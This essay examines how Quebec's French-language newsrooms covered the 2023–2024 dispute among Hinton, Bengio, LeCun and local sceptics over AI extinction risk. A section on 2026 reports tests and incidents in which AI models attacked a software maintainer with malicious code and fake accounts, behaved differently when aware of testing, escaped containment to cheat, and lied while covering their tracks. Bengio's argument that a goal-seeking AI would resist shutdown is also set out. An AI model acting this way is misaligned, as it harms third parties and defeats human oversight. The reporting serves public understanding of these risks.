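# The AI extinction debate in Quebec's French-language press, 2023–2024: Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and the sceptics

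## Hinton's departure from Google and how Quebec's newsrooms reported it

On 1 May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google, where he had worked for more than a decade, to speak freely about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). At the end of the month he and Yoshua Bengio, a colleague in Montreal, signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and dismissed such fears, did not sign. In Quebec the dispute was partly a local story, because Bengio taught at the Université de Montréal and was scientific director of Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, which he had founded. Some academics and columnists in the province called talk of extinction a distraction from the damage AI already does.

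An existential risk (in French, *risque existentiel*) is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause or could soon cause, such as discrimination, disinformation, surveillance and job loss. Hinton spoke about both in May 2023, and reporters writing short articles had to choose which to put first.

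### Three laureates and three newsrooms

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. The Association for Computing Machinery gives the award, and its podcast, ACM ByteCast, describes it as the highest honour in computer science. The association announced the 2018 award in March 2019, which is why *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) dates the win and the trio's nickname to 2019.

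Deep learning trains a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes a result to the next layer. Training compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this a great many times. Nobody writes the rules the finished network follows. Hinton took up neural networks in the 1970s as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in them. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* repeats his recollection that weekly meetings with his doctoral adviser sometimes "ended in a shouting match". Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard grew out of neural network research.

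Le Devoir, La Presse and Radio-Canada are among the main French-language newsrooms in Quebec. Le Devoir is an independent Montreal daily that Henri Bourassa founded in 1910. Its readership is small compared with La Presse's, but it is influential among academics and politicians and publishes their writing. According to an online encyclopedia entry, *Le Devoir*, the paper has held several forms of French-Canadian and Québécois nationalism, and a federalist, Claude Ryan, ran it from 1964. In October 2023 it became a registered journalism organization, which, according to Global News' *Le Devoir* page, lets it issue tax receipts to donors and accept money from charities.

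La Presse, also in Montreal, stopped printing at the end of 2017 and publishes free online, with a large newsroom and regular columnists. A non-profit trust has owned it since 2018. Radio-Canada is the French-language service of the national public broadcaster, with television, radio and a news site. Its journalists report and analyse but do not take editorial positions, so an opinion about extinction risk would normally come from a guest.

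### March to May 2023

Bengio had entered the public argument a month before Hinton, when he signed an open letter published in March by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The letter asked laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Its reasons included propaganda, the automation of jobs, human obsolescence and loss of control. It eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures.

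Mila (2023) announced Bengio's signature in a French press release at 12:01 a.m. on 29 March and invited journalists to a question-and-answer session, so Quebec reporters had access to a local expert from the first day. In English, Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* quoted the letter on an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. Two days later, the Montreal research consortium IVADO backed the letter's call in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and disclosed that several of its leaders had signed. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, Bengio said that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". Because this support came from the institutions that had built Montreal's reputation in AI, it is hard to describe the early alarm in Quebec as imported from California.

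Hinton did not sign the pause letter. He told Cade Metz of the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Metz's interview appeared on 1 May, and the French Caribbean news site Antilla Martinique reprinted the English text the same day as *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (2023). Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

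Within hours, Hinton corrected one implication of the interview. He wrote on Twitter that he had not left in order to criticise Google, but so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without weighing the effect on the company. *Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns AI becoming increasingly dangerous* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported this to Canadian business readers. Without the correction, readers could have taken the resignation for a protest against Google's conduct, when Hinton was worried about the technology whoever builds it and spoke well of his former employer. He also gave his age, 75, as part of the explanation, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

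On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement mentions no present harm, and because it sets no six-month deadline and makes no demand of any laboratory, people who would never have accepted the pause letter could sign it.

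### What Hinton warned about

Most of what Hinton told the New York Times concerned people and companies. He found it hard to see how anyone could stop "bad actors" from putting AI to bad uses, a remark that *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) used in its headline. He worried about convincing fakes. He also said that competition pushes the technology giants to release new systems dangerously fast, which puts jobs at risk and spreads misinformation. None of these dangers requires a machine with aims of its own, and many are among the present harms that critics of extinction talk accused others of neglecting.

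Hinton had a separate worry about losing control of AI. He told CNN that he had suddenly realised "these things are getting smarter than us", and that people should ask "how we stop these things getting control over us". Brown connects the resignation with this change of mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Only the worry about control bears directly on existential risk as defined above, but Hinton plainly saw the two worries as connected, since firms that race each other have less time to find out whether they can control what they build.

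### What the news agencies supplied

Newspapers get much of their foreign and technology news as wire copy, which is news agency text that many outlets print with little change. In French Canada, this copy comes largely from La Presse Canadienne, the French service of The Canadian Press, and from Agence France-Presse (AFP). The English versions from early May differ more than one might expect.

The Canadian Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk more openly* (2023) starts from Hinton's tweet. In its second paragraph, Hinton says that Google acted responsibly. A statement follows from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who praises Hinton's "foundational breakthroughs" and affirms the company's commitment to responsible AI. The story is therefore built around the correction, and its opening paragraphs describe the dangers only vaguely.

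AFP's report from Washington, *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to warn of the tech's dangers* (2023), draws on the interview and opens with Hinton quitting "to speak out". The fuller version in The Daily Star, *'Godfather of AI' quits Google*, moves immediately to "profound risks to society and humanity". Hinton invites readers to compare AI with what it was five years earlier and project the difference forward. The article then covers competition between companies, jobs, misinformation and bad actors. Newsrooms that ran AFP's text gave readers a fuller list of harms near the top than those that ran The Canadian Press's, and gave less prominence to Hinton's kind words for Google.

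DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) mentioned hoaxes near the top, along with Hinton's advice that scientists should be sure they control AI before they expand it, and carried the correction. An Associated Press text that The Christian Science Monitor published as *Heed the warning signs* opened more drily, with the remark that sounding the alarm about AI had become "a popular pastime" among people as different as Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger.

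None of these reports put "extinction" in the headline. The word reached headlines on 30 May, in reports that named different people depending on where they were published. The Associated Press's *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023) introduced Altman and Hinton as the notable signatories. In French, Le Progrès Égyptien led with Altman and Hassabis, put « extinction » in quotation marks, and later introduced Hinton as one of the field's founding fathers. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) named all three Turing laureates and noted that LeCun had not signed as of that Tuesday, which was the closest any of these reports came to dissent in its opening. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio warn “risk of extinction from AI”*, from the Canadian technology site BetaKit, began with the two Canadians and mentioned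 other signatories from Mila and from the Vector Institute, its counterpart in Toronto.

Searches found no article by Le Devoir, La Presse or Radio-Canada from the first week of May or from around 30 May, so the table includes only reports by agencies and other outlets. This gap reflects the limits of the searches and is not evidence that the three did not cover the story.

| Date (2023) | Headline | Agency or outlet | People named early on | What leads |
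|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | "'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk more openly…" | The Canadian Press | Hinton, Dean | Hinton's freedom to speak |
| 2 May | "'Godfather of AI' quits Google to warn of the tech's dangers" | AFP | Hinton | Dangers of the technology |
| 2 May | "AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field" | DW | Hinton | Hoaxes and human control |
| 30 May | "Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning" | Associated Press | Altman, Hinton | The extinction statement |
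| Undated | "Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio warn 'risk of extinction from AI' in public letter" | BetaKit | Hinton, Bengio | The two Canadian signatories |

The comparison suggests that a Montreal reporter could have added Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction warning and worked in the city. A newsroom that printed the Associated Press text unchanged would have left him out of the opening of its report. CBC, the public broadcaster's English service, did interview him. In its podcast episode *AI ‘godfather’ on the tech’s global threat*, recorded after Hinton's resignation, Bengio explained the near-term dangers and then what it would take for AI to threaten humanity. Radio-Canada, the French service, has its own journalists and programmes, so the episode doesn't show what it broadcast.

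Hinton appears in an essay from a Le Devoir summer series on university life. The essay mentions ChatGPT, so it dates from the summer of 2023 at the earliest. It quotes him as saying that "the aliens have arrived" and that people have failed to notice because the newcomers speak their language. Le Devoir introduced the piece by saying that AI is here to stay and that "we might as well tame it". The essayist compares AI systems to the heptapods, the visitors in Denis Villeneuve's film *Arrival*, who perceive the world differently from humans and turn out not to be invaders. Hinton's image could easily serve as a warning, but the essay uses it to introduce a reflection on living with something strange.

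### Coverage before the alarm

Researchers in Montreal had already asked why AI caused so little argument in the Canadian press. In *Entraîner l'actualité*, part of the international project Shaping 21st Century AI, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues examined Canadian coverage from 2012 to 2021 and treated the decade as a cycle of hype (*engouement*). Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) then developed the theory in *Freezing out*. They observe that mainstream coverage tends to stress AI's benefits and economic potential over its growing downsides, and ask how such a disruptive technology came to be "so uncritically embraced".

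Dandurand and colleagues treat AI as a cold controversy, in which researchers and policy specialists argue, sometimes fiercely, but little of the argument normally reaches readers of legacy media, the long-established newspapers and broadcasters. They call the processes behind this "freezing out". Studies in other countries have found similar patterns. Brennen and colleagues found in 2018 that industry announcements dominated coverage in British outlets, and Vergeer found in 2020 that Dutch media relied mainly on technology companies, scientific institutions and car makers. In 2024, however, Gourlet and colleagues mapped a range of AI controversies in the French press, so newspapers can report these arguments when they choose to.

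The Canadian report stops in 2021, before ChatGPT, so it cannot show how Quebec's newsrooms behaved in 2023. It does suggest that a famous scientist's resignation can look like a hot controversy and still get cold coverage. The Canadian Press text opens with statements from Hinton and Dean. Hinton compliments Google, Dean compliments Hinton, and neither disputes anything the other has said.

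## Hinton and Bengio's warnings against LeCun's dismissal

Dean had only compliments for Hinton, but LeCun thought Hinton and Bengio were wrong about extinction. He said so in 2023 and 2024 to reporters, on social media and in a debate in Toronto. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had developed much of the technology together, so none could dismiss another as ignorant of it. They disagreed about how fast it would advance and whether people could control the result.

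### How Bengio changed his mind

For most of his career, Bengio thought existential risk belonged to the distant future. He read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of machines more capable than people, and followed its reasoning but didn't feel that it concerned his own work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that at the time he expected human-level AI in decades or centuries. He thought the field needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons.

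When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes, and found some. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his reaction as "visceral" and adds that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to it. GPT-4 troubled him further. It reasoned visibly better than ChatGPT, yet he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. Bengio had spent more than two years on a new way to train networks that might give them deliberate reasoning. If scale alone was improving their reasoning, and research like his might supply what was still missing, his old estimate of when human-level AI would arrive was far too long. He replaced it with 5 to 20 years, at 90% confidence, which means between 2028 and 2043, counting from 2023.

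### The case for alarm

Bengio expected machines to surpass human intelligence almost as soon as they matched it, because computers can share knowledge much faster than people can. He credited this argument to a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, while an ordinary one-gigabit connection between two computers carries a billion, some 25 million times as many. Copies of the same network can also pool what they learn by exchanging their weights, so a thousand copies could each train on different material and all end up with what the others had learned.

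People could misuse such machines or lose control of them. Bengio already worried about misuse of the models available in 2023, because he thought someone with modest skills could use prompts or a little extra training to turn a harmless chatbot to malicious ends at almost no cost.

The risk of losing control arises when an AI system pursues goals. A chatbot only answers questions, but programmers had already built AutoGPT, which used a language model to pursue goals on the internet. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve that goal once it is off. Somebody could also give a system the goal of preserving itself. If the system is cleverer than its operators, they may not be able to overrule it, and it could come into conflict with humans without hating them. Bengio called such a system a "rogue AI". His definition, as jai,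 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes it, covers autonomous systems that could be "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction" of humanity.

A laboratory that studied a system like this for years before releasing it would lose ground to a less careful competitor, and governments that race each other face the same pressure. Bengio therefore did not rely on firms to restrain themselves. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) argued for immediate action to protect democracy and human rights as well as human survival. According to The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, he also called on the world's powers to form a "humanity defence group".

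Bengio argued that even a small chance of catastrophe was reason enough to act, without saying that catastrophe was likely. He recalled two physicists who in 1939 considered whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi put the chance at about 10% and, reluctant to assert what he could not show, thought the conservative course was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. On its own, this reasoning would justify precautions against anything a person can imagine, so it depends on Bengio's other claims, that the machines may come soon and that nobody yet knows how to make them controllable.

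Hinton shared the fear but had less faith in the remedies. He told CBC on the day he won the Nobel Prize in October 2024 that the benefits of AI were too great for anyone to pause it, according to Killam Laureates, the French-language page of a Canadian research prize he had also won. He had said in 2023, about controlling AI, that "it's not clear to me that we can solve this problem".

Bengio put more of his effort into institutions. By early 2024 he had joined a United Nations scientific advisory board, agreed to chair a report for the British government on the risks of advanced AI, and testified before a Canadian federal committee. The University Affairs profile *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, whose title quotes him, compares him with the nuclear scientists who campaigned late in life against the dangers of their own work.

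### LeCun's case

Reporters often quoted LeCun for his insults, though he had a serious argument behind them. At a Meta event in Paris in June 2023, he told the BBC that talk of an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous", according to Digital Trends. TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that he likened such fears to an "apocalyptic cult".

In a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun listed abilities he considered essential to intelligence: understanding the physical world, remembering, reasoning and planning. He argued that language models had them only in primitive form or not at all, and that people overlook this because they take fluency as a sign of intelligence. Later in 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the models were not as smart as a house cat, though very good at predicting the next word. TechSpot, which reported the remark, noted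 that he did not rule out human-level AI, but he thought it would require a different kind of system, not a larger language model.

From this LeCun concluded that it was too early to say how to make human-level AI safe. He compared the demand to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. Engineers later made jet engines extremely reliable by designing and testing actual engines, and he expected the same of AI. He also rejected the idea that an intelligent machine would want to take over. "This is a projection of human nature on machines," he told the BBC. He argued that humans compete for power because evolution shaped them as social animals, while a machine has only the objectives its designers give it. Bengio's argument about self-preservation directly challenges this last point, because the system he feared could resist being switched off without wanting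 power, simply because it could not finish its task once it was off.

Bengio and LeCun debated on 22 June 2023 before a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Bengio and the MIT researcher Max Tegmark supported the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, opposed it. A news report reposted by FIPA, a freedom-of-information association in British Columbia, shows that the two sides did not fully address each other's arguments. Tegmark imagined a system that designs bioweapons or improves itself. Bengio said that people believe conspiracy theories and sometimes do very harmful things. LeCun and Mitchell replied that AI could do good and lacked the agency for such harm. Their reply answers Tegmark's argument better than Bengio's, because a malicious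 person using AI would supply the agency.

LeCun did address malicious use when Rudyard Griffiths, the debate's host, interviewed the speakers beforehand for the Canadian site The Hub. He expected the many people with good intentions to use more powerful versions of the same technology against the few with bad intentions. This is plausible for spam or hacking, where defenders can repair the damage and improve, but less convincing for an engineered disease, which one group could release faster than everyone else could produce a vaccine.

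LeCun's defence of open research followed from the same trust in people. He wanted laboratories to publish their methods and let anyone download their models. Otherwise, he told Fridman, a few companies with proprietary systems would control everything people read and learn. Bengio's fear of cheap retraining is a reason not to release models openly, since a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

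LeCun made this argument as chief AI scientist of Meta, which gave away many of its largest models and whose strategy would have been damaged by rules against open release. Critics could reasonably ask whether he spoke for science or for his employer. According to VentureBeat, he and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, in turn regarded the fears as overblown or even as a story that large technology firms were using to consolidate power. That charge was hard to apply to Bengio, a university professor. A motive does not show that an argument is wrong, and LeCun's claims about memory and planning could be tested regardless of who employed him.

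### The exchange of October 2023

In October 2023 LeCun used a Facebook post to ask experts who did not believe in extinction scenarios to speak up. Bengio replied in the comments, where the two argued publicly. According to The Peak, Bengio worried that people could misuse an AI system, or that a system could put its own preservation ahead of human existence.

Hinton soon became involved in the quarrel, and LeCun told him that he and Bengio were helping those who wanted to ban open research. On 2 November, Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) reported Bengio's reply to LeCun that nobody knew whether the danger was real, and that this uncertainty was a reason to take it seriously.

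LeCun and Bengio were much further apart on control than on timing. LeCun accepted that machines might one day match people, but they disagreed about how soon and by what route. If language models were a dead end, Bengio's estimate of 5 to 20 years was too short. On control, LeCun expected AI to become safer gradually, as jets did when engineers studied failures that each killed a limited number of people. Bengio feared a first failure that nobody could correct, and an AI system, unlike a jet engine, might try to get around its tests.

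LeCun and Bengio also disagreed about the burden of proof. LeCun wanted evidence of a dangerous design before anyone restricted research, whereas Bengio thought nobody should build systems more capable than their makers without evidence of safety. Both could accept that nobody knew the odds and still reach different conclusions, so quoting either man further was unlikely to settle the matter for a newspaper reader.

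### How newsrooms presented the two sides

Canadian journalists already knew Bengio well. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, found his name nearly 500 times in 344 articles from a decade of coverage. Stephen Hawking, the most cited critic of AI, had 71 mentions. One journalist asked the researchers who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it". The researchers counted Bengio among the scientists who promoted AI when journalists called. When he changed his mind, newsrooms could therefore get warnings about AI from a scientist who had earlier promoted it to them.

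The same article, published on 20 April 2023, links to two Radio-Canada items. One is a segment of the radio programme *Tout un matin* on a moratorium on AI, with a web address that also mentions the arrival of nuclear technology. The other is a video titled « Entrevue avec Yoshua Bengio », so Radio-Canada had interviewed him by that date. English-language outlets also gave Bengio time to explain his reasoning. Mannie (2023) interviewed him for Global News in June, in a piece with an estimated reading time of 13 minutes.

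Searches found no article from 2023 or 2024 in which Le Devoir, La Presse or Radio-Canada contrasted Hinton's or Bengio's views with LeCun's. Medicine Hat News (2024), an English-language daily in Alberta, did so in a few lines on 8 October 2024, the day of the Nobel announcement. It recalled that Hinton had shared the Turing Award with "fellow Canadian Yoshua Bengio and American Yan [sic] LeCun", then said that the three now disagreed.

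The article begins that comparison with LeCun, giving his job at Meta and saying that he has "downplayed" existential risk. It reports his argument: "Bad guys can use AI for bad things," but many more good guys can use a more powerful version. It then says that Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, "appears to be more worried than ever." It names Bengio only in the list of winners.

Unusually, the article gives LeCun's reason and not merely an insult. But it presents his reason for not fearing criminals as his reason for not fearing extinction, and it omits his view that language models lacked basic parts of intelligence. It also describes LeCun as an employee of a technology company and Hinton as a man who gave up such a job. Fortune (2023) had also identified LeCun by his employer when it reported on the scientists' split a few days after Hinton's resignation. LeCun's employer is relevant,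 but without his argument next to it, a reader may assume that his job explains his view.

Coverage of the Nobel Prize, which Hinton shared with the physicist John Hopfield, could also have left out the dispute over AI risk. That morning Université Laval (2024), in Quebec City, offered journalists an interview with Christian Gagné, director of its Institut intelligence et données, about the effect of the laureates' work on the development of AI, in a notice that did not mention risk.

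Headlines could also distort the warnings. On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran the headline "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work". Bengio writes that he never said this to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on the idea of doing good, meaning that he was reconsidering the direction of his research. "Lost" suggests despair, and could easily lead readers to dismiss his argument as the product of a personal crisis. It is not known whether any Quebec newsroom repeated the phrase.

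### What happened to each case by 2026

LeCun's departure from Meta partly tested the suspicion about his motives. *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) reported in November 2025 that he planned to leave and start his own company. His opinion did not change after he left. In the autumn of 2026 the French technology site Developpez.com ran an article headlined *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, in which he said he had no fear of human extinction and thought Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was deluded on the subject. His new company, AMI Labs, gives him a commercial interest in the debate, but his employment at Meta can no longer explain his position. Manyika and LeCun (2026) again discussed the limits of mainstream methods and the importance of open science in a dialogue in the journal Daedalus.

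Progress in mathematics has done more to weaken LeCun's case. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error. Such results are hard to reconcile with the view that these systems barely reason, but they don't show that a machine understands the physical world as a cat does, the other half of LeCun's comparison.

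*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) adds evidence for Bengio's fears about control. It describes a July test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no harm. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often described such an attack as harmful. The test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use. Newer Claude models attacked less, which fits LeCun's expectation that engineers will fix faults as they find them. But those models also remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder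 to trust.

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* drew on other 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Five days later, on 16 September, BNN Bloomberg published an AFP interview, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), in which he asked for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. On 19 September, the Quebec broadcaster Noovo used the words « menace existentielle » in a headline for Van Dyk's article *Un des pionniers de l’IA dit qu’il est temps de «se réveiller»* (2026).

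The next evening Bengio appeared on *Tout le monde en parle*, Radio-Canada's Sunday talk show. The host cited a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and asked whether this was the « IA-pocalypse ». Bengio hesitated and said « Peut-être ». He then described groups of AI systems that had lied and covered their tracks, and warned that AI could design viruses and persuade people to help spread them. Lepage-Boily (2026), in *Un invité de «Tout le monde en parle» tient un discours inquiétant*, mentions no sceptic on the set, only the actress Suzanne Clément, who looked as worried as the viewers at home. On social media afterwards, some people welcomed the interview and others thought it lacked nuance.

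The host invited Bengio to make a forecast that he could not properly give. In November 2026 Agence Science-Presse, a Quebec science news agency, took up the same question in Pieuvre's *Y a-t-il vraiment un risque que l'IA détruise l'humanité?* The agency wrote that the risks of AI are real but that no one can calculate the probability of extinction.

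## Quebec academics and columnists who called extinction talk a distraction

In 2023 several Quebec academics thought the risk of human extinction from AI was getting too much attention. Their criticism contained three claims that people often treat as one: that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, that talking about extinction draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms (the distraction argument), and that such talk serves the companies that build AI. A person can hold any one of these without the others. Extinction could be a serious danger even if discussing it keeps a legislature from addressing discrimination, and a warning that benefits a company may still be true.

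### Dissent inside Mila

Quebec academics published their fullest version of the distraction argument in English, in the American magazine Noema, in the summer of 2023. Three members of Bengio's institute, Mila, wrote it with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. The three were Blake Richards of McGill University, and Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of the Université de Montréal.

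Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in response to the extinction statement. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that somebody builds a superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost any cognitive task. They then asked how it could kill everyone, and did not call extinction impossible.

They first rejected the idea that cleverer species naturally wipe out less clever ones. In the Late Devonian, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which probably contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably cleverer than plants. They wrote that one species destroys another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment.

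Richards and colleagues argued that each route to extinction has checkpoints, large and visible steps at which people could notice the danger and intervene. To compete with people for resources, AI would have to manage without them. At present people mine the metals, make the chips, build the power stations and lay the cables, so a system that killed them would cut off its own supplies. Richards and colleagues therefore expected AI to preserve people, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make oxygen. That would change only if machines ran the whole chain from mine to factory, and robotics was advancing far more slowly than software. To hunt people, AI would need control of weapons of mass destruction, and a stupid system in control of them could be as dangerous as a brilliant one. The third route was environmental damage, but AI's carbon emissions were tiny compared with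 those of construction and transport, and people decide how many data centres to build.

A superintelligence might also persuade people to build the power stations or fire the weapons. Richards and colleagues replied that the sensible defence is to fight existing manipulation with training and software like those used against phishing, because guessing at a superintelligence's tactics produces no policy. Their case is weak here, because a checkpoint protects people only if they are willing to stop there, and persuasion or a race between companies could lead them to ignore one after another. Their argument that AI would depend on human workers also doesn't rule out a permanent loss of control, because that need would give a machine a reason to keep the workers alive but not to leave them in charge.

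Some Quebec sceptics compared the claim that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss, eternal damnation, is infinite. The expected loss from an outcome is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. If the loss is infinite, the product is infinite for any probability above zero, so a one-in-a-trillion danger would outrank climate change. Societies don't act on this reasoning. They spend little on deflecting asteroids, for example, although large ones have hit the Earth before.

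The comparison refutes arguments that rely on infinities, but Bengio's did not need them. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, a finite number that can be weighed against other dangers. His disagreement with his colleagues at Mila was about how likely extinction was, and they said only that it was "extremely unlikely".

Richards and colleagues argued that extinction talk is a distraction because governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study a limited number of problems, and people take cues from one another about what matters. Making extinction a global priority would therefore draw attention and effort away from work on privacy, cybersecurity, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They added that work on these known harms would not make extinction more likely and might help prevent it.

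They did not want research on existential risk to stop, and they expected some of it, such as work on detecting manipulation, to be useful soon. They also thought most people raising the alarm were sincere but had not considered the side effects of doing so in public.

Sasha Luccioni, an AI ethics researcher in Montreal, took a similar position in a TED talk for a general audience, *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*. She wanted to turn attention from future existential risks to carbon emissions, copyright infringement and biased information.

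### The Montreal panel of August 2023

Bengio soon heard related objections at Mila, his own institute. On 14 August 2023, a panel he had initiated met there to discuss the major risks of generative AI. Juliette Powell, a technology consultant and author, moderated the discussion among seven specialists in computer science, law, philosophy, communication and political science. Afterwards, the organisers invited the speakers to answer questions in writing. Obvia, a Quebec-based research network on the social effects of AI, published the answers with IVADO and Mila as *The Major Risks of Generative AI* (2024). Two panellists, Golnoosh Farnadi and Claire Boine, were not available for the written version.

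Four of the speakers answered a question about the main risks, and each emphasised something different. The speakers did not rank the risks on a common scale.

| Speaker | Field | Main risks named | View of the most extreme scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer science | Malicious use, concentration of power, loss of control | Loss of control would come last and is the most uncertain, but could do the most damage |
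| Caroline Lequesne | Public law | Manipulation of opinion, pornographic deepfakes, attacks on fundamental freedoms | Possible, even probable, but not proven |
| Sonja Solomun | Communication | Power in the hands of a few companies, reproduction of social inequality | Not addressed in this answer |
| Jocelyn Maclure | Philosophy | Discrimination, violations of privacy, disinformation | Neither imminent nor likely |

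Lequesne, of the Université Côte d'Azur in France, came closest to the distraction argument. In the French version of *Les risques majeurs de l'IA générative* (Obvia, IVADO and Mila, 2024), she warned of « le sacrifice du présent au nom d'un hypothétique futur » (sacrificing the present for a hypothetical future). She added that the first victims of AI systems are people already economically and socially vulnerable, and that neglecting them would signal indifference. She also wanted governments to prepare for the darkest scenarios, and objected only to their devoting all their political energy to doing so.

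Maclure, who taught at McGill and chaired Quebec's commission on ethics in science and technology, doubted the scenarios themselves. He argued that intelligence evolved in living organisms that had to survive and reproduce, and that some of its properties may be impossible without living cells, even for an AI with a robot body. He admitted that all theories on this point were speculative. His doubt does not answer Bengio's argument about self-preservation, which did not depend on desires or feelings.

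In Policy Options, the online magazine of a Montreal research institute, Maclure and Alexis Morin-Martel, a doctoral student in philosophy, called the tone of the pause letter "hyperbolic", though Maclure did not accuse anyone of causing a distraction. The two also wrote that the sense of urgency about regulating AI had grown after the letter appeared. They were more worried about voluntary ethics codes. Large AI companies had adopted nearly 100 of these non-binding codes in five years, with generally weak effects on practice, and some used them to look responsible and avoid regulation. Maclure and Morin-Martel argued that AI ethics lacks the legal backing found in medicine, where the law turns the vague principle of respect for a patient's autonomy into definite duties such as obtaining informed consent. They wanted Ottawa to pass Bill C-27, which contained a proposed law on AI, and Quebec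 to adopt a law of its own.

Like Bengio, Hugo Loiseau, a political scientist at the Université de Sherbrooke, borrowed from nuclear policy. He proposed the non-proliferation regime as a model for international AI law, though he expected the most powerful states to restrict everyone else's AI weapons while building their own.

### Whether the alarm serves the industry

Suspicion of grand claims about AI in Quebec predates ChatGPT. Ravet (2018), in *L’éthique et l’intelligence artificielle*, an editorial in the Quebec magazine Relations, objected to comparing AI with human intelligence. He thought the comparison served only to assert the supposed superiority of machines, for the benefit of an « oligarchie », while a multibillion-dollar industry pressed people to adapt to its innovations as if they had no choice. Ravet was not writing about extinction, but warnings about superhuman machines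 make the same comparison, so his objection would apply to Bengio as much as to people selling AI.

In 2024 *Relations* published an exchange between Eric Martin, Sébastien Mussi, Jonathan Durand Folco and Jonathan Martineau. Écosociété had published a book by each pair in 2023. Martin and Mussi, who teach philosophy in Quebec's colleges, wrote *Bienvenue dans la machine*. Durand Folco, of Saint Paul University in Ottawa, and Martineau, of Concordia University in Montreal, wrote *Le capital algorithmique*, on accumulation, power and resistance in the age of AI. *Le capital algorithmique* describes a new stage of capitalism in which companies gain wealth and power by collecting data and developing algorithms.

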